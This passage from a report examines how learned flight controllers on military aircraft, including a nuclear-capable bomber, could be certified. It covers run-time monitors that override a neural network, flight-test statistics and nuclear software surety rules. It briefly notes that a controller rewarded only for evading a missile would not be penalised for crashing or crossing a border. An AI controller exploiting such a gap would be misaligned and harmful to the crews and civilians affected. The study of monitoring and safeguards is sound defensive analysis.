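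| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Suggesting a more efficient height | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | Logging crew hours | None |

The same route planner could fall into different categories depending on how it is used. If it flies detours by itself, it belongs in category 1 or 2, and engineers must analyse its code. If it only proposes detours, a programme could argue for category 4, which requires much less work. That argument is reasonable only if the crew can actually check each proposal, including the risk of being detected on the new route.

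At least one part of the U.S. Air Force limits how much engineers can count on a human check when they rate a risk. *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), in a supplement for the complex that runs wind tunnels and other test facilities, puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If a person's action is a main safeguard against an accident there, engineers may not rate that accident as less likely than "occasional". A catastrophic hazard with that probability is still a high risk in the Pentagon's table. The error rate may be higher than 1 in 10 when people rely on a computer, since the students in the 1999 automation experiment followed wrong instructions far more often than that.

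### Why learned software fits badly

For conventional software, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A requirement might read: "If the predicted clearance above the ground falls below 150 metres, command a climb." An inspector can find the lines that do this and the tests for clearances above and below 150 metres. Engineers must also explain or remove any code that does not trace back to a requirement. DO-178C, the main civil standard for airborne software, works this way.

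Instead of such lines, a neural network has a large set of numbers, called weights, that are set by training and determine how it turns sensor readings into commands. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes reinforcement learning, one way of training a network, for an autonomous wingman. The program tries actions in a simulator thousands or millions of times, receiving rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones, and the training adjusts the weights to earn more reward. Each weight affects many behaviours, so an engineer can't point to the weights that make the aircraft climb.

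Developers also tend to use learning where they can't write complete requirements. The goal "evade the missile", for example, doesn't specify what the aircraft must not do while evading. A program rewarded only for its distance from the missile isn't penalized for hitting a hill, crossing a border or colliding with another aircraft. Developers can add such penalties, but only for dangers they have thought of. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), likewise warns that engineers may struggle to describe the behaviour of such systems fully through requirements.

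Testers can't try every input to a neural network. If a network takes 20 readings and each can have ten values, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer running a million tests a second would need about three million years to try them all. Conventional software can have just as many combinations, but engineers can read its code and see, for example, that it treats every clearance above 150 metres alike, so a few well-chosen tests can represent the rest. They usually can't assume this with a neural network, because it may behave well at two tested points and badly somewhere between them.

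Retraining a neural network makes evidence from earlier tests less useful. When programmers correct a line of ordinary code, they can work out which other parts depend on it and retest those. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so the earlier results may not hold for the new controller. The need to repeat tests conflicts with the Air Force's wish to update its mission software often, although the separate flight software can stay unchanged.

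Once training stops, a neural network normally gives the same output for the same input every time, so testers can repeat a failure, though they can't easily predict where the next one will be. *WG-114*, the page of the AI working group at EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is therefore misleading for many flight controllers when it refers to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

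MIL-STD-882E doesn't forbid software like this. If a programme can't complete the required code analysis, its manager can record a high risk and ask a senior official to accept it. Accepting that risk may be sensible for a cheap drone over a test range, but the official has little evidence of how high it is.

### How much flying would prove it?

The obvious alternative is to fly the aircraft and count failures. If failures occur at random at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none in a given number of hours is

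chance of no failures = e^(−rate × hours)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below some limit, testers need enough hours that an aircraft failing at that limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through them cleanly. Solving for the hours gives

hours ≈ 3 / rate

For a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, the testers need about 300,000 hours without a failure. For one in 10 million, they need 30 million. The next table assumes that each aircraft flies 400 hours a year:

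| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours | Fleet of 100 aircraft | Test force of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 7.5 years | 125 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 750 years | 12,500 years |

One failure along the way raises the first requirement from 300,000 hours to about 474,000, or nearly 12 years for the whole fleet.

The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. If the Air Force changed it every six months, 100 aircraft would fly only 20,000 hours on each version. Even with no failures, that would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 6,700 hours. The flights also have to resemble combat missions, because even a thousand quiet hours over Nebraska are weak evidence of how the software would perform among jammers and hostile radars.

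Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous controller might take hundreds of billions of hours. This seems too high for most purposes, since even the usual target for airliners, one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, would take about 3 billion hours to demonstrate. But 3 billion hours is also impossible, so their conclusion that traditional verification is infeasible still holds.

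Simulators can accumulate test hours much faster than flight tests. Army Recognition reported that Lockheed Martin trained a missile-evasion program on billions of simulated missions before it flew. Simulation is an excellent way to find failures, and simulated failures cost little. It is weaker as proof that no failures remain, because a simulator contains only the faults and surprises that its builders put in.

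### A simple guard for a complex controller

Run-time assurance avoids having to prove that the complex controller is safe. A simple, verified monitor watches the controller during flight and overrides it before it leads the aircraft into danger. A basic version works like this:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would take the aircraft in the next moment, and whether a backup manoeuvre could still save it from there.
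3. If the backup would still work, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If the backup would fail, the monitor blocks the command and the backup takes over.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of danger, the complex controller gets its job back.

The monitor and the backup can be small enough for engineers to trace and test with ordinary methods. The complex controller can then make mistakes without causing an accident, provided that the monitor switches to the backup in time. The monitor has to find the latest safe moment to switch, because switching earlier interrupts useful flying.

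For example, suppose a faulty controller puts an aircraft into a 10-degree dive at 200 metres a second, and the backup takes one second to respond. It then pulls up until the aircraft is level. The height lost is

height = speed × sin(angle) × delay + speed² × (1 − cos(angle)) / ((n − 1) × g)

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and n is the pull in multiples of g. During the delay the aircraft loses about 35 metres. A fighter pulling 5 g loses another 15 or so, for a total of about 50 metres. At 2 g, a more plausible figure for a large bomber, the pull-up itself takes 62 metres and the total is about 97. The bomber's monitor must therefore act about 1.3 seconds earlier than the fighter's. In a 20-degree dive the totals would be about 130 and 314 metres.

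A monitor can also keep a bomber from crossing a border, but it needs much more room. A bomber flying straight at the border at 900 km an hour, and turning away in a 30-degree bank, travels another 11 km towards it before flying parallel to it. The monitor also has to allow for error in the position given by the navigation system. With the 24 km protection level from the earlier example, the turn would have to start when that position is 35 km from the border.

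Switching abruptly between controllers can be rough on a mission and on a pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler system called Guardrails. Several times over the next few seconds of simulated flight, it checks how close the backup manoeuvre would bring the aircraft to a limit, and takes the smallest margin it finds. It then mixes the two commands:

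command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot notices nothing. λ rises as the margin shrinks, and when it reaches 1 the backup has full control.

In five flights from Edwards Air Force Base, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force uses for flight research. A pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on g-force, height and position, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within them in all 14 test scenarios. By the same arithmetic as before, 14 successes rule out only a failure rate above about 19% per scenario. The mathematics behind the system is stronger evidence, because it guarantees safety if the model of the aircraft is right and the sensors are accurate. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports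 a simulation of the X-62A in which a similar system restrained a neural network instead of a human pilot, and prevented violations after the researchers had tuned the system's settings.

Adding a monitor can also change the safety work required. One independent safeguard can move a learned controller from category 1 to category 2 of the Pentagon's table, but the required work for a catastrophic hazard stays the same. With several independent safeguards, the controller might qualify for category 3, which doesn't require code analysis, the step that makes the least sense for a neural network.

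A monitor can only enforce limits that engineers can express as measurements, such as height above ground, distance to another aircraft or distance to a border. It can't enforce a rule against attacking the wrong target, because checking that rule requires the same judgment that the complex controller was supposed to supply. The backup can also create a new danger. For example, pulling up keeps a low-flying bomber from hitting a hillside but may expose it to radar.

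### What Auto GCAS and the X-62A have shown

The best evidence for run-time assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a backup for human pilots. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has passed out in a hard turn, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at the last instant.

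Before the automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service, testers flew 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. This result gives 95% confidence that the system would fail less than once in about 560 pull-ups like those in the tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The F-35 has carried it since 2019, and in May 2026 the Air Force said it was expanding and upgrading the version on the F-16.

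The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Weber (2024) notes in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses. About three-quarters of aircraft losses would therefore still occur, and a bomber would need other monitors for its other hazards. Auto GCAS also relies on GPS, so a false position could make it check the wrong terrain.

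Learned controllers have flown far less. Four companies' AI programs first flew the X-62A in December 2022, over about 17 hours, according to Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*. Later programs flew it in practice dogfights. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, sat in the front seat during one, and neither he nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.

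The tasks have since become more realistic. The Aviationist reported in February 2026 that Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion program had flown more than 100 test points on the X-62A. In April 2026 another program made 27 intercepts against a real T-38 jet over eight flights. It used live infrared readings, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated ones, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). If all 27 succeeded, they rule out a failure rate above about 10% per intercept. That would be encouraging for a research program but far from proof of airworthiness.

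A parallel series of flights that month tested rules meant to keep an outside company's program within limits set by the operator. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* doesn't report how often those rules had to intervene, which would be one of the most useful results for judging the software's safety. The Air Force plans to add a radar and data links to the aircraft next.

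The X-62A has several safeguards for testing learned controllers. FlightGlobal notes that a safety pilot is always aboard. The aircraft also has built-in "safety trips" that switch off an experimental controller and restore the normal F-16 controls when the aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight conditions. For a test in which a neural network would join formation with another aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues proposed adding run-time assurance to these safeguards. They also assumed daylight, clear weather, no nearby traffic and a minimum height that ruled out hitting the ground. These precautions are sensible for a first test, but a bomber crosses oceans at night and in cloud, and without a crew the safety trips would have to hand control to another program instead of a pilot.

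### Good software, bad data

On 23 February 2008, a B-2 called *Spirit of Kansas* crashed on take-off from Andersen Air Force Base in Guam, although its flight-control software had worked as designed. It was the first crash of a B-2. Both pilots ejected, one was injured, and the Air Force lost an aircraft it valued at $1.4 billion.

A B-2 has 24 air-pressure sensors. Its computers use their readings to calculate height, airspeed and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. That morning, moisture had got into three of the sensors, and their readings disagreed with the other 21. *The Unknown Known* (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), a NASA safety briefing based on the Air Force's accident report, describes what happened next.

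The crew saw a message that the air data needed calibration. Technicians followed the published procedure, which adjusted the three wet sensors until they agreed with the dry ones. This cleared the message, which was the only sign of a fault, but left the moisture in the sensors. An hour later the crew taxied out and switched on the sensors' heaters, as their checklist required. The heat dried the sensors, so the correction for moisture now made their readings wrong.

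A caution light came on for several seconds during the take-off run. The aircraft had already passed 100 knots, the speed for deciding whether to stop, and the crew continued. The display showed about 140 knots at lift-off, but the true speed was 12 knots lower. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the wings produced about 16% less lift than they would have at the displayed speed.

Just after lift-off, the computers calculated a negative angle of attack, as though air were striking the wing from above, and raised the nose to 30 degrees. This would have been the right kind of response if the angle had really been negative. At that speed and height, raising the nose caused a stall, and the aircraft hit the ground 17 seconds after lift-off.

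Tracing the code to its requirements would not have prevented this, because the code met its requirements. A run-time monitor that used the same air data would not have prevented it either, because it would have received the same false angle and allowed the pull-up. A monitor that also used the inertial system might have detected the problem, because accelerometers and gyroscopes don't depend on air pressure. Even a sign showing the runway's elevation could have helped, because the altimeter was off by 136 feet before take-off and the crew had nothing beside the runway to compare it with.

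Some technicians had known since 2006 that heating the sensors before calibration solved the problem. Nobody had added this step to the official procedure, partly because people thought the calibration affected only the altimeter. The investigators had to consult engineers who had left the programme more than ten years earlier to find anyone who understood how much depended on the calibration. The Air Force has since added the heating step to the procedure, according to Stars and Stripes. A hazard analysis is limited by how well the people who write it understand how the parts affect each other, and those people retire during the decades a bomber is in service.

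### The first CCA crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company airport in the California desert, in the first known flight accident in the CCA programme. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a safety review traced the cause to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and after a joint review with the Air Force, the type was flying again by 21 May.

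Weight matters most at take-off, when an aircraft has little speed or height to spare. If the weight entered in the autopilot is 10% too low, the autopilot will underestimate the aircraft's minimum flying speed by about 5%. An error in the centre of gravity is worse in some ways, because it changes how strongly the nose responds to the controls.

The official cause leaves open whether the autopilot used a wrong formula or someone gave it a wrong figure for fuel or equipment. The two errors would need different remedies. A software change could correct the formula or add a check on the figure. General Atomics is also the manufacturer, so a published accident report would be better evidence than its own account.

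The fault was in flight autonomy, and nothing in that account suggests that machine learning or tactics were involved. Separating the flight software from the mission software doesn't correct mistakes already in the flight software. An independent check before take-off, such as comparing the autopilot's figure with the load on each wheel, might have caught this mistake.

### Standards for machine learning

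Engineers have known for years that the existing rules don't fit learned software. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) described where the civil standards fall short for machine learning. SAE, an engineering society, has since been writing a new standard with EUROCAE, called ARP6983 or ED-324. It covers how to develop machine-learning equipment for aircraft and gather the evidence a certifier needs.

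The standard is running late. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A separate study of what it lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. That gap matters for combat aircraft because Hobbs and colleagues assumed their wingman would use reinforcement learning. The first edition may therefore help more with software that recognises runways or other aircraft than with software that decides how to fly.

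Europe's aviation safety regulator, EASA, proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation, but EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent work doesn't list it. EASA sorts AI into levels by how much a person still does. On a bomber, software that suggested a detour would be at Level 1, and software that flew the detour under a pilot's supervision would be at Level 2. An uncrewed bomber without a radio link would be at Level 3, "advanced automation", in which people have little or no chance to intervene.

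EASA's guidance first covered Level 3 and reinforcement learning in June 2026, in a draft open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it wants applicants to show that the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. This is a better test than counting approvals, and the Air Force could apply it to a bomber crew without waiting for a standard.

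None of these civil rules binds the US military, whose own safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, gives no specific guidance on machine learning. A Pentagon working group found 62 gaps of all kinds in the standard and planned for a possible successor, MIL-STD-882F (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). An Air Force supplement of May 2026 still applies the 2023 revision of MIL-STD-882E. The Air Force ordered its first production CCAs in June 2026, so it is buying aircraft for AI pilots before either the civil or the military standard for such software is ready.

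## What does a nuclear role add to certification?

Before a B-21 can carry a nuclear weapon, the Air Force has to certify it a second time, for the safety of the weapon as well as the aircraft. The rules are part of nuclear surety, the US military's term for its safety, security and control measures for nuclear weapons. They restrict software much more than the ordinary safety standard does, and any change to the software that handles the weapon needs new approval. This conflicts with the Air Force's wish to update the bomber often.

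### The four standards

The Pentagon's four surety standards require "positive measures", such as locks, codes and procedures. The Department of the Air Force (2023) applies them to its aircraft in a design manual, DAFMAN 91-118. In these rules, prearming is the first step in readying a weapon and can be reversed, while arming prepares the weapon to fire when its fuze signals.

1. No nuclear explosion in an accident. A weapon that crashes, burns or falls from the aircraft must not produce a nuclear yield, which the standard sets at the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The bombs that scattered plutonium at Palomares in 1966 produced no nuclear yield, so an accident can meet this standard and still be a disaster for the people living nearby.

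2. No deliberate use without authority. Nobody may prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon except on emergency war orders or at the direction of a competent authority. On a bomber, this covers a rogue crew member, a saboteur on the ground and a programmer who hides a command in the software.

3. No accidental use. The aircraft must not take any of those steps by mistake, either in normal flight or in a credible emergency such as a fire. Software faults mostly fall under this standard.

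4. Adequate security. Guards protect the weapon at its base, and a crew that has to land elsewhere can stay with the aircraft until help arrives. An uncrewed bomber would sit there alone.

A bomber could stray across a border with its weapons safely locked and still meet all four standards.

### Certifying the aircraft and certifying the people

The Air Force certifies equipment and people separately. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) describes both processes. For design certification, the Air Force checks that the aircraft and the weapon work together, confirms that the design meets the safety criteria, approves operating restrictions called weapon system safety rules, and approves the technical manuals. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency certifies the bomb itself.

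To gain operational certification, a command must train its people for the mission, certify their reliability and pass an inspection. In 2007, a crew flew with six nuclear warheads without knowing it because people and procedures had failed, which a better aircraft design would not have prevented.

Design certification applies to a particular aircraft, weapon and software version. In 2022 the Air Force certified three aircraft designs for the B61-12 bomb: the F-15E in April, the B-2 in July and the F-35A in September. The B-2's certification letter names the software release, P6.2.1. The B-21 is expected to carry both the B61-12 and the LRSO missile, so it will presumably need design certification with each.

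### Separate steps and separate switches

The design manual requires that no single component failure can authorise, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon. It also requires that, before an authorised attack begins, no two independent human errors or unauthorised acts can do so.

To release a bomb, the aircraft must send two independent commands, one to unlock the rack and one to let the weapon go. The lock is mechanical and has to hold the weapon even if the release mechanism operates at full force. Opening it takes two separate human actions, and it closes again if the power that holds it open fails. The manual also sets numerical limits for failures in normal conditions:

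| Failure | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| The aircraft sends the prearm signal by accident | 1 in a million per aircraft, over the system's lifetime |
| A weapon comes off a locked rack | 1 in a million per weapon station, over the system's lifetime |
| A weapon comes off an unlocked rack | 1 in 1,000 each time the crew unlocks it |
| A missile wrongly confirms that its navigation is good | 1 in 1,000 per missile |

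For a fleet of 100 bombers, the limit on accidental prearming is one chance in 10,000 over the life of the whole fleet. Testers can't confirm by flying that a design meets this limit, because they would need about three million aircraft lifetimes without a failure. Engineers have to calculate the risk from the design. The prearm signal, for example, is a coded sequence of events that can each take two values. If the sequence had 24 events (an illustrative number), random noise would reproduce it about once in 17 million tries.

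The limit for an unlocked rack is much looser. If crews unlocked 100 weapons during an attack and each rack only just met the limit, the chance of at least one weapon coming off early would be about 10%. Crews therefore have good reason to keep the racks locked until shortly before release.

In an aircraft with more than one crew member, two people must consent through physically separate controls before a nuclear weapon can be released, in line with the two-person concept. The aircraft can have a bypass for one-person missions, but the design must prevent anyone from activating it in flight. If one of a B-21's two pilots fell seriously ill during a mission, the other could still fly home but couldn't release a nuclear weapon.

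The manual's rules for combat aircraft do not describe one with nobody aboard, so an uncrewed nuclear B-21 would need new criteria or an approved exception. The rack must lock again when the operator withdraws consent, so the designers would have to decide whether a broken link counts as withdrawal. If it did, jamming would stop the attack, and if it didn't, jamming would keep the operator from cancelling it, as with orders and recalls. The manual already lets an aircraft with several nuclear weapons hold consent that its crew gives after reaching a set point, but that crew is still aboard and can withdraw it.

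### What the software may do

A second manual, DAFMAN 91-119, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (Department of the Air Force, 2020), is mainly about "critical signals", the commands and data that ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. An authorised person must initiate each signal that readies a weapon. Software may issue the final release command only after two distinct human actions, though cancelling takes only one. The two actions for release can both come earlier in the sequence, so the release itself can be automatic.

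The manual gives an example of a design to avoid, a system that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator flips a switch. Congress later used much the same principle when it called for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision.

If the software detects a serious fault that it can't correct, it must return to a safe state. The manual suggests putting a small device between the main computer and the weapon. This device switches off the critical functions if it stops receiving a regular "keep alive" message. As with run-time assurance, engineers then have to verify a small component instead of a complicated system.

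Other rules restrict how programmers write the code. The software may not change its own instructions or those of another program. It may not contain the prearm signal in a directly usable form, and may assemble the signal only after an operator acts. Source code must be "intelligible and easily audited" by outside checkers. Software that cancels a command or makes a weapon safe may not use any algorithm that runs at random.

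The manual never mentions AI or machine learning, but these rules would make a neural network very hard to certify. The ban on self-modifying code would probably apply to a network that kept learning in flight, even though it would change its weights and not its instructions. The manual counts data files and parameters that affect a weapon system's operation as software, and the Air Force may field only the exact configuration it has certified. A network with fixed weights would avoid this problem, but checkers still couldn't audit millions of weights as they would lines of code. In practice, the 2020 rules seem to keep neural networks away from critical signals.

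### Who checks the code

The Air Force Safety Center decides which of three checks each piece of software needs:

| Check | Who does it | What they look for | Typical software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-check analysis | An independent organisation | Errors, unintended actions and sabotage | Anything that can start, alter or validate a critical signal, or that shares memory with such software |
| Technical evaluation | An independent organisation | Whether nuclear functions work as required | Navigation sources and software that passes on targeting data |
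| Regression testing | Usually the developer | Whether an update has disturbed nuclear functions | Updated software that connects to nuclear software |

The independent checkers can't work for the same company as the developers or tell the developers which tests they ran. The developer can't hire them onto the same programme for at least three years. At the end, the checkers should rebuild the software themselves and compare it bit for bit with the delivered version.

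Two navigation sources that work in different ways, such as inertial navigation and radar, may not need a technical evaluation, but the software that combines them "would most likely require" the stricter cross-check. On a bomber, that software includes the Kalman filter, which in the earlier example accepted a position fix that was 5 km wrong.

The design manual also requires that a guided bomb arm after release only if its guidance unit confirms that it can reach the target area. But the guidance unit relies on its own estimate of where the bomb is, so this test wouldn't detect a wrong starting position from the aircraft.

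### The dispute over the F-35

In an evaluation that ran from July 2022 to October 2023, the Inspector General found that the Air Force had followed all the rules when it certified the designs of the F-15E, B-2 and F-35A for the B61-12. The evaluators checked that each required task had the right documents, signatures and dates, and interviewed the officials involved. They did not assess the technical accuracy of the work, so the finding is good evidence that the Air Force completed the process but weak evidence that the software is safe.

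The F-35A's software check caused a dispute over its independence. The checkers used a laboratory belonging to Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, whose engineers set it up and ran it. They reported that the company was "reluctant to provide full access to the source code and laboratories". In October 2021, the Safety Center's head of weapons safety objected that the check did not meet the independence rules. The Center later agreed with the F-35 office on how to proceed, accepted the check and certified the aircraft's safety design in July 2022.

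The Inspector General concluded that the checkers had stayed independent, based partly on interviews with them and their own signed statement. The Safety Center replied that they had not always been independent and that it had needed to step in. The Center seems to have the stronger case on the facts, because the checkers themselves wrote that they "had to rely on" Lockheed Martin at times. But the rules required technical, managerial and financial independence without defining any of the three, which makes a breach hard to prove.

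The Inspector General recommended that the software manual explain how to choose the checkers, define and document their independence, say when they may use a contractor's laboratory, and explain how to record software changes during a check. The Air Force agreed and promised a new edition by April 2025, but it was still rewriting the manual that June (Air Force Materiel Command, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, 2025). More than 80 experts attended a three-day meeting on the rewrite (Segura, *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*), and the Air Force then expected to publish the new edition later that year. The latest public edition still appears to be the 2020 one, amended in 2022.

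The B-21 could run into the same problem if Northrop Grumman owns the only laboratories that can run its software.

### The B-21's timetable

In June 2015, a few months before the Air Force chose a manufacturer, it told Air Force Magazine that the first version of the bomber would be "nuclear-capable on day one". Officials had previously said that the nuclear equipment would come in a later version. The Air Force planned to finish nuclear certification "within two years", while conventional testing continued. Its acquisition chief expected the bomber to be ready for duty in 2024, which would have made it available for nuclear missions as early as 2026.

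That timetable is out of date. If the B-21 becomes operational in 2027, as the Air Force hopes, and nuclear certification still takes two more years, it would come in about 2029. This estimate is only an extrapolation from an eleven-year-old plan.

### Frequent updates and a frozen design

The B-21's open architecture is meant to make frequent updates easy, but nuclear certification covers one fixed version of the software. Suppose the Air Force released an update every three months and an independent check took a year. If all of a nuclear-armed bomber's software needed that check, the bomber would always be about four versions behind.

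The software manual bans continuous delivery, the practice of sending out updates as soon as they pass the developer's own tests, for any software that needs an independent check. The rest of the aircraft's software may change often if the designers isolate the nuclear part on its own processor or in a strictly separated area of memory. The nuclear part may send out status reports, but it must not accept data or commands from the software that changes often.

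If the Safety Center and the independent checkers approve this arrangement, the Air Force can update the other software without certifying it every time, but it must still run automated regression tests on each release. The Center can also order a new check of the nuclear software, even if that software has not changed, once enough small changes have accumulated around it.

### A hypothetical update to the route planner

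Suppose an enemy deploys a new radar, and programmers give the B-21's route planner a better model of it. The layout of the B-21's software is not public, so the outcomes below are inferences from the published rules.

| What the planner does | What it touches | Likely requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a detour on its own display | Reads the aircraft's position and sends nothing to the weapon system | Isolation is enough, with regression tests |
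| Flies the detour through the autopilot | Flight controls | Isolation is enough if the weapon system takes no data from the planner or the autopilot; otherwise the Safety Center must decide |
| Runs in the same memory area as the weapon controls | Nuclear software | Cross-check analysis |
| Sends new target coordinates to the weapon | Targeting data | Technical evaluation at least |
| Adds its own position fixes to the navigation system | Navigation that the weapon relies on | Technical evaluation, and probably a cross-check of the software that combines the fixes |

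A better radar model by itself would fall under one of the first two rows, so a well-isolated planner could get it quickly. If programmers have to rebuild the nuclear software along with the planner, they must run regression tests and show that the nuclear part is identical, even if they haven't changed its code. Moving the nuclear software to a new processor or building it with different tools requires a new independent check.

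The planner is harder to isolate when the update concerns the target. If a mobile missile launcher has moved, the planner might calculate both a new route and new coordinates for the weapon. The simplest way to keep the planner isolated is to have a pilot type in the coordinates. The software manual already exempts aircraft mission planning software from nuclear safety design certification because an operator who enters the target shows human intent.

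This rule protects the weapon from a faulty command, but a pilot can comply with it and still enter wrong coordinates copied from a screen. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often follow a computer's wrong advice. A second pilot who checked the coordinates against the original intelligence report would be a better safeguard than one who checked only for typing errors.

As long as the planner was isolated from the weapon system, the ordinary safety process would cover its choice of route, even if it sent the bomber across a border. The weapon system safety rules would be a natural place to require a pilot's approval for such detours.

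### A data link to uncrewed escorts

The same reasoning applies to a link between the bomber and its escorts, though this is again an inference from the rules. If the link only sends the crew's orders and returns pictures to a separate display, isolation should be enough for the software. But a new transmitter can disturb nearby circuits even when the software is isolated, so the Air Force would also have to show that the radio's emissions can't affect the weapon.

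A link that helps the bomber navigate would need more checking. If the bomber's navigation system used position fixes from an escort, an enemy who faked those fixes could mislead the weapon as well as the aircraft.

Targeting would complicate certification the most. The software manual covers any program that "receives, stores, processes, or transmits data" used to target a nuclear weapon. If an escort found the missile launcher and its coordinates went straight to such a weapon, the manual would, on a plain reading, cover the escort's own software. Each new version would need an independent check before the escort could fly that mission, and a neural network that recognised the launcher might never pass one. The Air Force could avoid most of this by letting escorts protect a nuclear-armed bomber but never send targets directly to its weapons.

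## What are China, Russia and France building?

The US Air Force has published detailed rules for nuclear-armed aircraft but has not committed to uncrewed escorts for the B-21. France has ordered development of such an escort for the Rafale, its nuclear-capable fighter. China has flown a stealthy uncrewed jet in formation with crewed fighters, though no public evidence shows it flying with a nuclear bomber. Russia tried a similar aircraft over Ukraine and apparently had to shoot it down.

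### China's bombers

China's nuclear bomber is the H-6N, whose basic design comes from the Soviet Tu-16 of the 1950s. It carries one large ballistic missile under its fuselage, and TWZ's *China “Just Not There Yet” On H-20 Stealth Bomber* lists the nuclear-capable JL-1 among the types it can use. In August 2026 China released its first official footage of an H-6N carrying the JL-1, according to Satam's *China Shows H-6 Bomber Carrying Nuclear-Capable JL-1 ALBM* (2026).

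Chinese state media described the missile in different ways. China Daily presented it as the first display of China's ability to deliver a nuclear strike from the air, according to RIA Novosti's *Китай впервые показал возможности по нанесению авиационного ядерного удара* (2026). In the Global Times article *PLA documentary debuts H-6N bomber carrying single large missile*, Liang (2026) quoted an expert who said the missile could attack ships or ground targets. Liang also identified the bomber's escorts as two J-20s, which are crewed stealth fighters.

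The H-20 is China's planned stealth bomber. China revealed the programme in 2016, and state media have said the aircraft will have nuclear and conventional missions, according to a Pentagon report quoted in 19FortyFive's *China’s H-20 Bomber Won’t Fly Until 2030s, Pentagon Report Suggests*. The Pentagon has estimated its range at more than 10,000 km. If that figure is roughly right, the bomber could fly to Guam, about 3,000 km from the Chinese coast, and back without refuelling. Striking Hawaii, about 8,000 km away, and returning would require a tanker or a very long-range missile.

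Nobody outside the programme seems to know when China's H-20 bomber will fly. Zhao reported in *China’s H-20 long-range stealth bomber will not appear until the 2030s* that in 2024 the Pentagon expected a debut in the 2030s. The Pentagon's December 2025 report left out the H-20. This suggests only that the Pentagon had little new to publish, because the report's new format concentrates on recent information, as Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*.

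Gen. Davis of Global Strike Command told TWZ that the Chinese are "just not there yet". Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said in *How China's Stealth Technology Stacks Up* (Altman, 2026) that he didn't know the H-20's timing and hadn't seen any intelligence since leaving office. China has published nothing substantial about the H-20's software or how its crew would control it.

### The GJ-11, according to China

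China has disclosed far more about the GJ-11, an uncrewed flying wing that carries its weapons internally. It first showed the aircraft at a parade in 2019. An air force film in November 2025 revealed that the GJ-11 had entered service and showed it flying in formation with a J-20 and a J-16D, a crewed electronic warfare aircraft. The film is good evidence that the three can fly together, but it doesn't show who was directing the drone.

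A year later, on 9 November, state television reported that the GJ-11 had hit its target with the first shot in its first live-fire strike, according to a summary in Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). Operators control the whole flight from a command cabin and send instructions to manage the aircraft's pitch and bank. This sounds closer to remote piloting than to the American YFQ-44A, which handles its own flight controls.

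If the description is accurate, people closely control the GJ-11 while the link works. A drone flying at 10 km drops below a ground station's horizon after about 400 km, and beyond that the link needs a satellite or another aircraft to relay signals. This limit may be one reason the Chinese military can load the cabin onto a transport aircraft and fly it to the front. A GJ-11 escorting a bomber across the Pacific would need a relay, more autonomy or a controller in another aircraft.

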